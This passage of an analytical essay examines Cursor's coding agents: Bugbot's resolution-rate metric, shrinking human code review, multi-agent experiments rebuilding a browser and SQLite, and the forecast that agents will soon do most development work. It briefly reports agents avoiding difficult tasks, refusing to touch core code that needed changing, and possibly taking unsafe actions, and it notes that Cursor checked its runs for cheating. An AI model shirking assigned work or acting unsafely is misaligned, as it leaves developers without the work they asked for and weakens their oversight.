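Cursor judges Bugbot by its resolution rate, the share of reported bugs that developers fix before they merge. A language model compares each comment with the final code to decide whether the developer fixed the bug. The rate was 52% when Bugbot left its test phase in July 2025. Zhao's *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules* puts it at 78% by April 2026. On the same measure, the closest rival, Greptile, scored 63%, and Google's Gemini Code Assist scored 31%. Cursor's *Building a better Bugbot* credits about 40 major experiments with raising the rate above 70%, and says the number of resolved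 bugs per pull request more than doubled.

Zhao treats the unresolved comments as false alarms. But a developer may ignore a real bug because of a deadline, or make a harmless change because her team expects her to answer every comment, as Cursor's team does. Bugbot can also automatically fix the problems it reports, which could raise the resolution rate without anyone deciding whether those problems were real.

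The rate also leaves out the bugs that Bugbot misses. Suppose a batch of pull requests contains 100 bugs, and Bugbot reports 50 problems, of which developers fix 39. Its resolution rate is 78%, but at least 61 bugs remain. Cursor's *Bugbot is now over 3x faster, 22% cheaper* (2026) reports that a later version finds 10% more bugs per review, which is encouraging, but it doesn't give the total number of bugs either.

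Bugbot relies partly on people to identify problems it missed. It creates new rules from reactions and replies to its comments, and from human reviewers' comments about those problems. If people review less because they trust Bugbot, it will have fewer of these corrections to learn from.

Agents also increase the load on automated tests. Nelle said Cursor's agents had pushed so much code that they overloaded the company's CI. He compared running ten times as many agents to hiring ten times as many engineers, since both have the same effect on the test servers. Cursor's staff joke that whenever someone mentions a feature, somebody already has a pull request for it, but it is still hard to turn that pull request into a change they are confident enough to merge.

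GitHub has had similar trouble. Its chief technology officer, Vlad Fedorov, blamed months of poor reliability on unexpectedly heavy load from agents. The Pragmatic Engineer obtained figures showing that the load had grown about 3.5-fold in two years, and wondered why GitHub couldn't handle that growth.

### Changes that nobody accepted by hand

Developers working with an agent in Cursor's editor can review its edits and accept or reject them before committing. Cursor's Developer Habits Report for spring 2026 tracked the share of agent changes that reached a commit without a separate manual acceptance step. That share rose from 7% in January 2026 to about 35% by mid-March, then levelled off and was 36.3% in mid-May.

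The chart counts changes rather than developers, so it doesn't support The Pragmatic Engineer's interpretation that around 40% of developers "no longer personally check the code". Cursor's heaviest users produce so many changes that the share of developers could be much smaller.

Developers who skip the acceptance step may still review the code. One developer might let her agent commit freely, open a pull request and then read every line of it on GitHub. Another might click "accept" on everything without looking. Cursor's measure would count the first developer's changes as unaccepted and the second's as accepted, even though only the first read the code.

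Cloud agents, which commit to their own branches while the developer is away, may also account for some of the jump. If Cursor counted their changes, the February release would have raised the share even if developers were as careful as before.

SonarSource, which sells code-checking tools, asked developers about checking more directly in a survey. It reports that 96% don't fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% always check it before committing. The other 52% could include people who nearly always check.

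### What happened to review at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. Hao He also led the earlier study of Cursor in 807 open-source projects. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, along with records of when each developer used Cursor or Claude Code. The company dropped Cursor in February 2026, the month of Truell's post.

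Early adopters were already more productive than their colleagues, so a simple comparison of users with non-users would have exaggerated the effect of AI. The researchers instead compared each developer's output with her own earlier output, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Their basic model was

log(yᵢₜ) = αᵢ + γₜ + βAᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Here y is the number of pull requests that developer i wrote in month t, α is her usual level, and γ is the effect of anything that affected everyone that month. A is 1 if she used AI and 0 if she didn't, β is the effect of using it, and ε is the variation left over. The researchers then added a term for how much AI-written code she had accumulated. They estimated a gain of about 12% when a developer started using AI, rising to 46% at the level of use in April 2026.

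The company met its target, increasing monthly pull requests per active developer from 21.2 to 44.3. He and his colleagues can't tell how much of the rise beyond 46% came from AI, because that part of the rise reached users and non-users at the same time.

Review changed more than the quality measures did:

| Share of pull requests | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
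| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end. People left written comments on roughly 39 of the first 100 and 65 of the later 310, so the total amount of careful review increased. But the number of pull requests that no human reviewed rose from about 11 to 99.

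Careful review also stayed slow. In 2026, the slowest tenth of pull requests with written human comments took at least 73 hours from first commit to merge, up from about 63 before the surge. The company kept up by letting more work bypass human reviewers.

None of this caused a visible collapse in quality. Reverts fell slightly as a share of pull requests, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This helps Truell's case, since a company can apparently cut human review by a quarter without needing many more emergency repairs.

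But reverts and quick fixes only catch problems that someone notices soon. The duplicated rules for erasing projects wouldn't appear in either measure until somebody changed one copy, perhaps a year later. He and colleagues accept that they can't rule out long-term costs. They also regard the company as close to a best case, because it had many new projects and didn't limit spending on AI tools. The company relied on AI reviewers to handle the extra work, and the study didn't test whether videos would have helped.

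### Agents' pull requests in public

Much of the academic research on agents' pull requests uses AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 GitHub repositories, according to *VeeReview* (2026). The data comes from 2025, before Cursor's agents could record videos of their work.

Projects accept agents' pull requests less often than people's, and larger changes less often than smaller ones, according to the survey of earlier research in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026). *VeeReview* cites a rejection rate of 46% for bug fixes that agents proposed. Some pull requests are rejected for reasons other than bad code, such as duplicating other work or being abandoned by reviewers. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites an inspection of 717 closed agent pull requests that found no visible reason for a third of the rejections.

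Acceptance is an equally rough guide to quality. The same paper cites evidence that nearly half of Claude Code's merged pull requests needed human revision first, and that a merge is a weak indicator of the quality of the code that follows. According to research cited in *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), developers modify agents' code less often than human code, but their modifications are more often corrections. The low rate of modification could mean that the code is good or that people avoid touching it. Reverts don't show which explanation is right, because teams also revert changes during a redesign. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) doesn't use them as a main outcome for this reason.

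Researchers disagree about how many of these pull requests people review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma et al., 2026) compared agents' and people's pull requests in the same repositories. About 71% of the agents' pull requests had a recorded review, but in 58% of those, only other agents had taken part. People therefore left a review on about 30% of all the agents' pull requests (0.71 × 0.42). They may have read the code in others without leaving a comment.

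*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports more reassuring results. The share of agents' pull requests that projects merged without review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the 14% for pull requests written by people. The share is an average that gives every repository equal weight, so a few huge projects can't dominate it.

Projects that skip some reviews merged 69% of agents' changes to tests without review, compared with 41% of refactors and 25% of bug fixes. A refactor reorganises code without changing what the program does, which may make skipping its review seem safe. It is also the kind of change for which a video is least useful, because the application should look identical before and after.

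The table shows more recent figures for individual agents, from Amplifying's index in June 2026. The index counts a pull request as reviewed only if someone other than its author left a review on GitHub. The review column covers only repositories that belong to an organisation or have at least ten stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark). Cognition makes Devin, and Google makes Jules.

| Agent | Merged pull requests with a human review | Pull requests merged |
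|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 87.5% | 66.4% |
| GitHub Copilot | 78.3% | 80.5% |
| Devin | 41.7% | 61.3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 38.7% | 87.1% |
| Jules | 37.5% | 43.3% |
| Claude Code | 33.3% | 91.5% |

Cursor's users appear to be the most careful. Cursor's merge rate is close to the 59% to 67% the company reports for its cloud agents. Claude Code has the highest merge rate and the lowest review rate, probably because many of its users merge their own work. If a solo developer read every line before merging, the work would still count as unreviewed.

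The agents' review rates are based on only 230 pull requests in total. Amplifying's *Autonomy* (2026) sets a minimum of ten per agent, so Cursor's 87.5% could come from just 14 out of 16. With a sample that small, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 65% to 95%. Amplifying's *Cursor* (2026) reports that Cursor's rate had fallen to 70.7% by August, but chance could explain the difference.

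Across repositories of all kinds, Cursor's rate fell from 60% to 40%. Each figure comes from 120 pull requests, so chance is a less likely explanation, but Amplifying may have sampled a different mix of projects.

In a much larger count, only 8.2% of Cursor's merged pull requests had any review on GitHub, even including reviews by bots. Amplifying limits how many pull requests it samples from each repository, so a personal project that merges thousands without review has little effect on the 40% but a large effect on the 8.2%. The 40% better describes how a typical project behaves, while the 8.2% better describes what happens to a typical pull request.

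The December edition of Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) says that a human still reviews most merged agent work, but only 44% of the 268 pull requests in its own August sample had a human reviewer.

### The warning about shaky foundations

Two months before his post, Truell warned at a Fortune conference against trusting AI-written code without looking at it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Cursor CEO warns vibe coding builds ‘shaky foundations’*). He defined vibe coding as a method in which "you kind of close your eyes" and ask the AI to build something. He compared it to putting up four walls and a roof without knowing what is under the floorboards or how the wiring runs. The house may stand at first, but as the builder adds more floors, "things start to kind of crumble".

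A critic could argue that the third era asks developers to do this, since a video shows the finished feature but not the missing ownership check in its code. Truell's forecast also depends on each person handling far more work, which is hard if they have to read all of it. gu-log's *Cursor CEO* (2026) reports that in March 2026 he announced that cloud agents had made a million commits in two weeks with "little human intervention". His colleague Nelle told Latent Space that if models run for too long without anyone cleaning up, the code gets sloppy and the abstractions go bad, which sounds a lot like the crumbling house.

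Truell has a good reply, which is that he warned against not looking at the code at all, and his February post still has developers reviewing code as well as artifacts. In the December talk he also said that programmers could increasingly hand over whole tasks, so he didn't see delegation itself as the danger. When an agent tests its work and then Bugbot, CI and a human reviewer check it, the code is far from unexamined. gu-log makes a similar point about the million commits, taking "little human intervention" to mean that nobody had to supervise the agents while they ran. People still started the tasks and reviewed the results.

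Truell's two statements are consistent as long as people review the code, which depends on how much of it there is. Greptile's median pull request in March 2026 changed 110 lines. At ten lines a minute, a developer could read ten pull requests of that size in just under two hours, which leaves most of the day for other work. Reading 50 would take her more than nine hours. At some point between ten and 50, she would have to start skipping code, and the February post doesn't say which code would be safe to skip.

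Truell's warning about adding floors to weak foundations could also be tested at the company that He and colleagues studied. AI raised developers' output there by 44% in repositories created since 2022. In older ones the gain was 12%, too small to distinguish from zero. The newer repositories also use more modern technology, which may explain some of the gap. If unread code does weaken the foundations, the 44% gain should shrink as such code accumulates in those repositories.

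## Running many agents at once and the developer's changing job

When agents write more code than developers can read, developers need another way to control what goes into the product. Truell says they should build "the factory that creates their software" and spend their time on the agents, the agents' instructions and the checks on what the agents produce. The metaphor covers three arrangements, and a team can adopt any of them without the others.

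| Arrangement | Who starts a job | Who divides it up | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person runs several agents | The developer | The developer | She asks for a tooltip, a billing fix and a new export format before lunch |
| Agents direct other agents | The developer | An agent | She asks for a mobile version of the application, and an agent splits the job into 200 tasks |
| Agents start unprompted | An event or a schedule | Whoever wrote the instructions | A bug report arrives at night, and an agent looks for the cause |

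The habits Truell described in February belong in the top row. Cursor had already experimented with agents that direct other agents, and a week after his post it released agents that start unprompted.

### One person and ten agents

Nelle starts ten agents each morning and spends about two minutes on each result, which is well within what one person can manage. If every agent works for half an hour, as the one that added the tooltip did, he could keep 16 going, by the same calculation that gave a limit of three for a turn-by-turn developer.

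He told Latent Space that switching between local agents used to be the painful part. He would forget which copy of the project held a change, start another copy, and wait five minutes for it to build. Now he moves between browser tabs, each with its own machine. Whitmore checks on her agents from her phone, so they can work while she commutes or sleeps. She said she was busier than ever because she now attempts more.

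Sixteen agents on that schedule would return about 240 results in an eight-hour day. Few people can think of 240 useful tasks a day and describe each one clearly. To use more agents than that, a developer has to hand over a larger goal and let an agent work out the tasks.

### A browser from hundreds of agents

Cursor tried running many agents at once on a web browser, one of the most complicated kinds of program. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes early designs that failed. The agents had equal status and coordinated through a shared file, where each claimed a task and recorded its progress. Only the agent holding a lock could write to the file, which was meant to stop two agents from claiming the same task. Agents held the lock for too long or failed to release it, and 20 of them did about as much work as two or three should have.

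Cursor then removed the locks. An agent could read the file at any time, and its update failed only if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks. They made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for a whole feature.

The design that worked gave agents different jobs:

- Planners explored the code and created tasks. A planner could start sub-planners for particular areas, such as the part that draws text.
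- Workers each took one task, finished it and submitted the change, without coordinating with other workers.
- A judge decided at the end of each cycle whether the work should continue. The next cycle started afresh, which kept agents from drifting away from the goal.

Cursor also tried using an integrator agent to check quality and resolve conflicts, but dropped it because it became a bottleneck. Lin found that the wording of the prompts mattered more than the choice of model or harness.

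Hundreds of agents ran at once for nearly a week and wrote over a million lines of code in 1,000 files. Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, puts the number of agents in the thousands. Every's *What the Team Behind Cursor Knows About the Future of Code* (2026), based on an event that Cursor sponsored, gives three million lines and a token cost of $80,000. Lin also writes that the agents used trillions of tokens "toward a single goal". That seems inconsistent with the cost, since even one trillion tokens for $80,000 would be eight cents per million, and Cursor paid about 72 cents per million in its most expensive graded run six months later. The token count and the cost probably cover different amounts of work.

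Truell's post announcing that the browser "kind of works" drew over six million views, according to *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026). Programmers soon noticed that the project was failing its own CI and had no build instructions, problems that Cursor fixed within days. Willison then built the browser on his Mac and opened two pages, as he describes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), a note on Lin's article. Google's home page was mostly right, but its buttons had no styling and a huge plus sign floated beside one of them. His own blog was readable, but a closing quotation mark was repeated in the wrong places. Willison took these faults as a sign that the agents hadn't wrapped an existing browser engine.

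He had predicted a browser of roughly this quality for 2029 and was impressed, but he did not expect such projects to compete with Chrome soon. Nelle told Goldman that he "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today". Goldman added that such systems were expensive and raised security worries. Cursor later described the browser as a proof of concept that fell far short of polished software.

The same article reports two experiments on code that Cursor meant to use. One agent made the company's video rendering 25 times faster, and Cursor merged the change. The other experiment moved Cursor's interface from the Solid web framework to React. It took over three weeks, added 266,000 lines and removed 193,000. The result passed CI but still needed careful review. At ten lines a minute, one person would need 11 working weeks to read the additions.

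### Rebuilding SQLite

In July 2026, Cursor compared its earlier system with a redesigned one by having both rebuild SQLite, a small database program that runs inside most phones and web browsers. It chose this task because the earlier system had struggled with it. Cursor gave the agents SQLite's 835-page manual and told them to write the program in the language Rust, without access to the internet, SQLite's source code or its tests. It then graded the results on millions of database queries with known answers, from a test suite the agents didn't know about.

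In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin explains that the new system kept the planners and workers but separated them more strictly. Planners never write code, which keeps the details of one function from crowding the overall design out of their working memory. Workers can give all their attention to one narrow task because they never plan. Lin suspects that this separation matters more than the number of agents running at once.

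Much of the redesign dealt with ways in which hundreds of agents get in one another's way:

| Problem | What went wrong | Cursor's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Split-brain design | Two planners unknowingly built the same thing in different ways | Planners make the design decisions themselves, and never let two branches of the work settle the same question |
| Contention | Two planners kept undoing each other's changes | Agents record decisions in shared documents, and the code links to them |
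| Merge conflicts | Workers overwrote a colleague's change or abandoned their own | A neutral agent resolves the conflict |
| Megafiles | Many agents added a little to the same file until it became huge | Workers flag the file, and another agent splits it up |
| Ossification | Agents refused to touch core code that needed to change | An agent may break core code if it leaves a comment explaining why |

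The remedy for merge conflicts reverses Lin's January conclusion that workers could handle conflicts themselves. In the July comparison, the old system running on Grok 4.5 produced 68,000 commits and more than 70,000 conflicts in two hours. One file had 7,771 conflicts involving 1,173 agents. The new system made about one seventieth as many commits in the same time, or about one every seven seconds, and had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours. It reached 80% on the tests, while Cursor had to pause the old run before its second hour ended.

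The new system also used several reviewers with different information. One saw everything a worker had done, another saw only its output, and another saw only the finished code. Three reviewers that each miss 30% of faults would together miss only 2.7% (0.3³) if their misses were independent, but still 30% if they all missed the same faults, which is why Cursor varied the models as well.

After four hours, the new runs had scored between 73% and 85%, and the old ones between 11% and 77%. All four new configurations later reached 100%. The costs, including two that The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* read off Cursor's chart for models working alone, varied far more than the scores:

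| Models | Cost | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 plans, Composer 2.5 works | $1,339 | 100% |
| Grok 4.5 does both | $1,928 | 100% |
| Fable 5 plans, Composer 2.5 works | $2,234 | 100% |
| Opus 4.8 alone | $5,153 | Graded only informally |
| GPT-5.5 does both | $10,565 | 100% |
| Fable 5 alone | $20,057 | Graded only informally |

Workers cost $9,373 in the GPT-5.5 run and $411 in the cheapest one. A good part of the saving probably came from using fewer tokens, though The Decoder attributes it almost entirely to Composer's lower price. By The Decoder's own count, the GPT-5.5 run used 14.7 billion tokens and the cheapest run 2.6 billion. A stronger planner didn't guarantee a lower bill. Fable 5 planned with fewer tokens than Opus 4.8, but its workers used several times as many.

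The code's structure improved along with the scores. With Fable 5 as planner, both systems eventually passed every test, but the old system's database engine had 64,305 lines and the new system's had 9,908. This is the best evidence that agents can do some of the tidying that Nelle said in February still needed people.

SQLite is an unusually favourable test, though. Few products come with an 835-page manual describing what they should do, or with millions of test queries that have known answers. SQLite's code is also public, so the models had very likely seen it in training, even though Cursor withheld it during the run. The tests check only the answers to queries, so a database can pass them all and still be slow or lose data in a power cut. The smallest engine that passed had 4,645 lines of code, fewer than six for each page of the manual, so it may not implement everything the manual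 describes.

Cursor's staff checked each run for cheating and uneven work, and found none worth reporting. The code they published comes from Opus 4.8 working alone, one of the two runs they hadn't formally graded. Lin writes that the code looks great at first glance but that nobody has analysed it in depth. He had wanted to use the newer GPT-5.6 Sol too, but it fell into runaway spirals, and there was no time to adjust the prompts. A company that changes models every few months may have to adjust its prompts each time.

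Large groups of agents have also worked on software that people already use. The Decoder reports that 64 copies of a prerelease Fable 5 did most of the work of rewriting Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, in a different programming language. They wrote over a million lines of code in 11 days for about $165,000.

### From experiment to product

Cursor's customers first got agents that run without a prompt in March 2026, when the company launched Automations. According to Cursor's *Automations*, an agent can keep notes from past runs to do better next time. Cursor's guide, also called *Automations*, suggests using them to look for bugs in recent changes and sort bug reports. Engineers at the software company Rippling used them to collect meeting notes and turn Slack threads into tickets, according to Pulse 2.0's *Cursor: Automations Launched For Always-On Agentic Coding Workflows*. Rippling's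 examples are useful office work, but they don't increase the share of software that agents write.

Cursor 3, released in April, was designed for developers running several agents. Truell and Asif describe a sidebar that gathers all of a developer's agents, including those started from a phone or from Slack, and a window for working across several codebases. The developer still had to give each agent its task.

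Projects, released on 10 September, added agents that direct other agents. Lindh calls it "the concrete implementation of that vision", referring to Truell's February post. Two weeks later Cursor released Rollouts, the product mentioned earlier that looks for faults after release. Lalkaka introduces it by saying that writing code is "no longer the slow part". Before the merge, Rollouts reads the diff and writes a plan that lists the risks, the effects the change should have, and anything the team's monitoring can't detect. It can also notify the author, pause the release or prepare a revert. A companion product, Security Reviewer, looks for missing permission checks, like the one that let anyone delete anyone else's project in the earlier example.

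A further release in October fits Truell's factory metaphor best. Lalkaka's *Introducing the Agent SDK* describes a toolkit that lets a team define its own agents in code, test them, and review changes to them like any other software. In about a day, one team at Cursor built an agent that checks every pull request against the team's collected lessons from past mistakes and cites the relevant lesson when a change contradicts one. Those developers built a piece of the factory, since the agent will keep checking changes they never see.

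Cursor says it used its own agents to rewrite the application that it released as Grok Build in November. The company claims that a small team of engineers, project managers and designers finished in a few weeks what they had expected to take several months (Faisal, *Cursor Is Now Grok Build*, 2026). The longer figure is an estimate, like the 18 months that Faire's migration would supposedly have taken by hand. Smith thinks the biggest bottleneck is now checking the work (*SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*, 2026).

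### How a coordinator runs a project

Suppose the archive application has 300 buttons, each with its own styling, and the team wants them all to use one shared design. In Projects, the developer explains this to a coordinator, an agent that only assigns work and writes no code, so it can answer her at any time.

1. The coordinator sends agents to find the buttons and record how they differ.
2. It proposes a method, and the developer corrects it. She might point out that the delete button has to stay red.
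3. It sends out other agents, each of which converts a few buttons, tests them and opens a pull request.
4. The developer reviews the early pull requests closely. If they hold up, she reviews less, and the coordinator continues with the rest.

The agents work on different machines, so each Project has a set of files that Cursor copies to all of them. If one agent discovers that it has to log in as a guest to see the export button, it writes this down, and later agents don't have to rediscover it. The SQLite system had a similar folder, which Cursor limited to a fixed number of lines. Shared notes can also spread mistakes. If an agent looks for the export button's tests in the wrong place and writes that there are none, every later agent starts with the same error.

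A coordinator can also subscribe to events. It can monitor a Slack channel, run every morning, or follow the developer's pull requests, fixing those that fail CI and starting the next batch when one merges. Projects therefore combines all three arrangements in the table: the developer can run several Projects at once, each coordinator directs its own agents, and some of their work starts automatically.

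Lindh describes an engineer at Cursor who uses a Project to keep the company's interface consistent. At first the engineer checked every fix. Now the coordinator scans each new pull request and adds an automatic rule against any mistake that comes up a second time. On its current course, the Project will soon handle between 20 and 100 pull requests a day. At 100, she would have less than five minutes for each even if she did nothing else for eight hours, so Cursor expects her to look only where she thinks it necessary.

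### Thirty per cent or six times

Cursor's evidence that Projects makes people more productive is that new users merged 30% more pull requests and people who mainly use Projects merged six times as many. Nobody assigned engineers to either group, and the sixfold figure in particular could arise even if Projects did little to raise output.

Suppose most engineers merge ten pull requests a week, while five others are running migrations and would each merge 40 with ordinary cloud agents. Those five adopt Projects because it suits migrations, and each then merges 60. They now merge six times as many as their colleagues, but Projects has raised their output by only half.

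Automated work could also inflate the number. Developers at the company that He and colleagues studied merged about two pull requests per working day. If one of them set up a Project that produced ten small fixes a day, and her employer credited them to her, her daily total would rise from two to twelve. That would also be a sixfold increase, even though she might have spent the day on something else.

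The 30% is more believable, because it falls within the 12% to 46% that He and colleagues estimated for AI use in general, and includes people who haven't yet reorganised their work around the product. Timing could still inflate it, because an engineer is likely to try Projects when she has a big job to start, and she would have merged more that month anyway. Cursor could avoid this problem by giving its next product of this kind to randomly chosen teams first and comparing them with the other teams a month later.

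### The work left for people

Specifying the product becomes a larger part of the developer's job. Lin concludes from the SQLite experiment that the scarce thing in software will be "the right description of intent". He compares a group of agents to a compiler, which translates code into instructions a processor can run. But he notes that a compiler preserves the code's meaning at every step, while agents may change it at any step. If the team's description doesn't mention that guests may not delete projects, one of several hundred agents will have to guess, and the team may never learn what it guessed.

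People also still judge the results, because somebody has to decide whether a feature is worth having. Nelle told Latent Space that when colleagues discuss a cloud agent's work in Slack, they argue about whether to release it and whether users will understand it, and no longer discuss who will write it. Designers and salespeople can join these discussions, so programmers may not be the only ones doing this part of the job for long.

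Programming experience still matters most for correcting the structure of the code. Nelle said that Cursor needs people who have built systems before and can recognize good patterns, and that it doesn't require new hires to be skilled with the latest AI tools. The SQLite results suggest that agents will take over some of this work, since the new system kept its code in nine packages while the old one had spread it across 54. But people at Cursor spent about six months diagnosing that problem and designing the remedies, which is the job Truell describes.

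*The Factory Model* argues that coding has changed dramatically but the core of software engineering has not. That seems right for people who already spent most of their time on design and review, but it is less comforting for junior programmers, whose job was mostly coding.

### Programmers who want to keep editing

Some programmers would rather read and change the code themselves than manage agents, because a small edit can be quicker to make than to describe, or because editing helps them keep track of how the program works. Latent Space's host had complained to OpenAI that its Codex app could display files but not edit them. Other early testers called this a "design smell", a sign that something in the design was wrong. Nelle, whose own web interface has no file editor either, first answered "Just tell the agent" when the host raised the point again.

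Cursor has sent mixed signals about the future of the IDE (integrated development environment), a code editor with tools for running and testing programs, and the product Cursor became known for. In January 2026 Lee Robinson, who leads its developer education, said at Every's event that "The IDE is kind of dead". In April Truell and Asif assured customers that they could switch back to the IDE at any time, and promised to keep investing in it "until codebases are self-driving". Nelle likewise said that Cursor wants to offer everything from delegating a feature to inspecting a single line. The editor remained after the change to Grok Build.

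That answers the complaint about the tool, at least until the promise expires. It does little for a programmer whose workplace has changed. If her colleagues' agents submit 300 pull requests to a part of the program she knows well, she will lose track of it even if she writes all her own code by hand. If her employer sets a target like the doubling of pull requests at the company that He and colleagues studied, she may have little time to use the editor even though it is still available.

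### From $20 a month to thousands

Nelle told Latent Space that spending has risen with each of Truell's eras. People paid about $20 a month for Tab, and now pay hundreds to work with local agents. He said spending was already reaching thousands of dollars a month per person when many agents run for long periods on their own machines, and could reach tens of thousands. This fits the earlier estimate of about $2,200 a month for a developer who gives ten tasks a day to one of the strongest models.

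Whether that is worth paying depends on what the developer costs. Suppose her salary and other expenses come to $15,000 a month:

| Spending on AI per month | Share of her cost | Gain needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 0.1% | Almost none |
| $300 | 2% | 2% |
| $3,000 | 20% | 20% |
| $20,000 | 133% | She has to produce more than twice as much |

An employer could buy Tab without much thought, but it needs evidence before spending $3,000 a month on agents. The 17% increase in commits that Demirer, Musolff and Yang measured for autonomous agents would not quite cover that cost, even if the extra commits were as valuable as the rest. In a country where a developer costs her employer $2,000 a month, the agents would cost more than she does. Adoption should therefore be fastest at rich software companies with expensive engineers, such as Cursor.

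The SQLite experiment suggests that prices don't have to rise as far as Nelle expects, since the cheapest graded combination cost about an eighth as much as the most expensive. But Cursor also benefits from how it achieved the saving. Composer is its own model, and Grok belongs to SpaceX, which had agreed to buy Cursor by the time of the test. The three cheaper graded runs all used Composer, Grok or both, while the most expensive used neither.

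Nelle denied that greed was behind the rising bills, and said that a tool that lets one person do the work of ten is worth a lot of money. He would be right if Cursor made programmers that productive, and customers can cancel if it doesn't. Cursor also has to pay part of its revenue to the companies that supply its other models. Still, a customer who moves from Tab to a fleet of cloud agents may spend a hundred times as much, so Cursor has a strong reason to tell programmers that their profession is moving toward such fleets.

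## The forecast that agents will do most development work by February 2027

In late February 2026, Truell forecast that agents working in fleets would do "the vast majority" of development work within a year. That year ends in late February 2027, so about twelve weeks remained at the start of December 2026.

Truell didn't define his terms. "Vast majority" must mean more than 51%, but it could start at 75% or 90%, so 80% is a fair compromise. "Development work" could mean writing code, finishing changes, or everything a software team does. "These kinds of agents" most naturally means agents like those in the post, with their own computers in the cloud, but a generous reader could count any agent that writes code. In April, Truell and Asif described the third era as one in which "fleets of agents work autonomously to ship improvements", which suggests agents working unattended, wherever they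 run.

Cloud agents already create more than half of the pull requests Cursor merges, but the forecast is about the whole industry, so the evidence has to come from outside the company. Three versions of the forecast are specific enough to test:

| Test | What it counts | Which agents qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Code | New code | Any agent, however closely a developer steers it |
| Pull requests | Merged pull requests | Agents that work unattended |
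| Labour | All the work, including design, review and keeping the software running | Agents that finish the work without help |

A team can pass the test based on code but fail the one based on labour. Suppose it takes 100 hours to add project sharing to the archive application. Writing the code takes 30 hours, and deciding how sharing should work, reviewing the code, releasing it and fixing what breaks take the other 70. If agents write 90% of the code and do nothing else, they have done only 27% of the labour.

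### Code written by any agent

JetBrains, which makes code editors, asked more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026 how they had produced the previous month's code for work. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* reports that, on average, agents had fully generated 47% of it, while developers had written 38% with some AI help and 27% by hand. These shares add up to 112% because developers chose ranges, such as 21% to 40%, and JetBrains used the midpoints. Scaling the total to 100% puts the agents' share at 42%.

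Only about 22% of developers said that agents wrote more than 80% of their code. The proportion was 32% to 35% in China, Japan and South Korea, and around 16% in Europe. Agents wrote 58% of the code produced by Cursor's users, which was above average but still well short of a vast majority.

An average across developers isn't the same as a share of all code, though, because some people produce far more than others. JetBrains sorted its respondents into three groups. Agents wrote 84% of the code of "agentic coders" (31% of developers), 40% of the code of "AI-assisted coders" (47%), and about 10% of the code of "manual coders" (23%). The agents' share of all code depends on how much more the agentic coders produce:

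| Code per agentic coder, compared with everyone else | Agents' share of all code |
|---|---|
| The same | 47% |
| 3 times as much | 61% |
| 10 times as much | 74% |
| 28 times as much | 80% |

Agents inflate line counts enormously, so a factor of 28 is less absurd than it sounds. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang estimated that developers who had adopted autocomplete, turn-by-turn agents and autonomous agents produced 17.3 times as many lines as before. If agentic coders outproduced everyone else by that factor, agents would write about 78% of all code. The real gap is probably smaller, since the other groups use agents too.

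Truell could therefore be right about lines of code by February, especially if developers have handed more of their coding to agents since the survey. Some teams already have agents write all their code. According to InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026), OpenAI's Brian Yang told a conference in November that the company had built its ChatGPT advertising product with Codex agents and no human-written code. Yang's engineers managed the agents and reviewed pull requests in batches.

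The doubts are about whether the forecast will hold for the typical developer. People may misjudge how much of their code an agent wrote, and C and C++ programmers still write 38% of theirs by hand. Yang himself warned that agents can write sloppy code and take unsafe actions, and he advised companies to adopt them gradually. Measured per developer, agents were writing less than half the code in the summer, and their share would need to rise by more than 30 percentage points in about eight months to meet the forecast.

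JetBrains also didn't ask where the agents ran or whether anyone was watching them. A developer who corrected an agent after every edit could truthfully have answered 100% while still working in Truell's second era. Passing this test would show that people had stopped typing code, which is a weaker claim than Truell's.

### Pull requests from unattended agents

The outside figure most favorable to Truell's forecast comes from Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring engineering teams. Its August 2026 report, based on 99 million pull requests from more than 1,300 companies, put agents' share at 48% among "top adopters". The report doesn't define a top adopter, and the share at a typical company is presumably lower.

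Jellyfish counts a pull request as an agent's if an agent's account opened it or made any of its commits. A pull request with 19 commits from a developer and one from an agent counts in full. But if a local agent writes everything and commits under the developer's name, the pull request doesn't count. Cloud agents more often have their own accounts, so the measure captures a larger share of their work, but it doesn't separate them from local agents.

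Amplifying found an agent's mark on 21% of 1,805 recent pull requests on public GitHub, which it sampled on two occasions ending on 31 October. But Amplifying's *Languages* reports 30.1% for all of October, across projects in 32 programming languages. Swift had the highest share of these languages, at only 42.6%.

Some of the gap between 21% and 30.1% may be noise. Amplifying's *Methodology* warns that its large estimates can swing by 30% to 40% between measurements, and a fall of 30% would turn 30.1% into 21%. The smaller sample is from 31 October, a Saturday, when fewer people are at work, which could raise the agents' share. It also seems to have missed most of Codex's work. Claude Code accounted for 19.4% of the sample and Cursor for 1.2%, which leaves fewer than 20 pull requests for all other agents combined, yet Codex opens more than twice as many pull requests as Cursor by Amplifying's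 weekly counts.

Both figures miss a lot of agents' work. Amplifying can't count work in private code, teams can switch the marks off, and 12 of the 34 agents it tracks leave no public trace. Squashing several commits into one during a merge can also erase a mark. But both figures are shares of pull requests opened, some of which will never merge.

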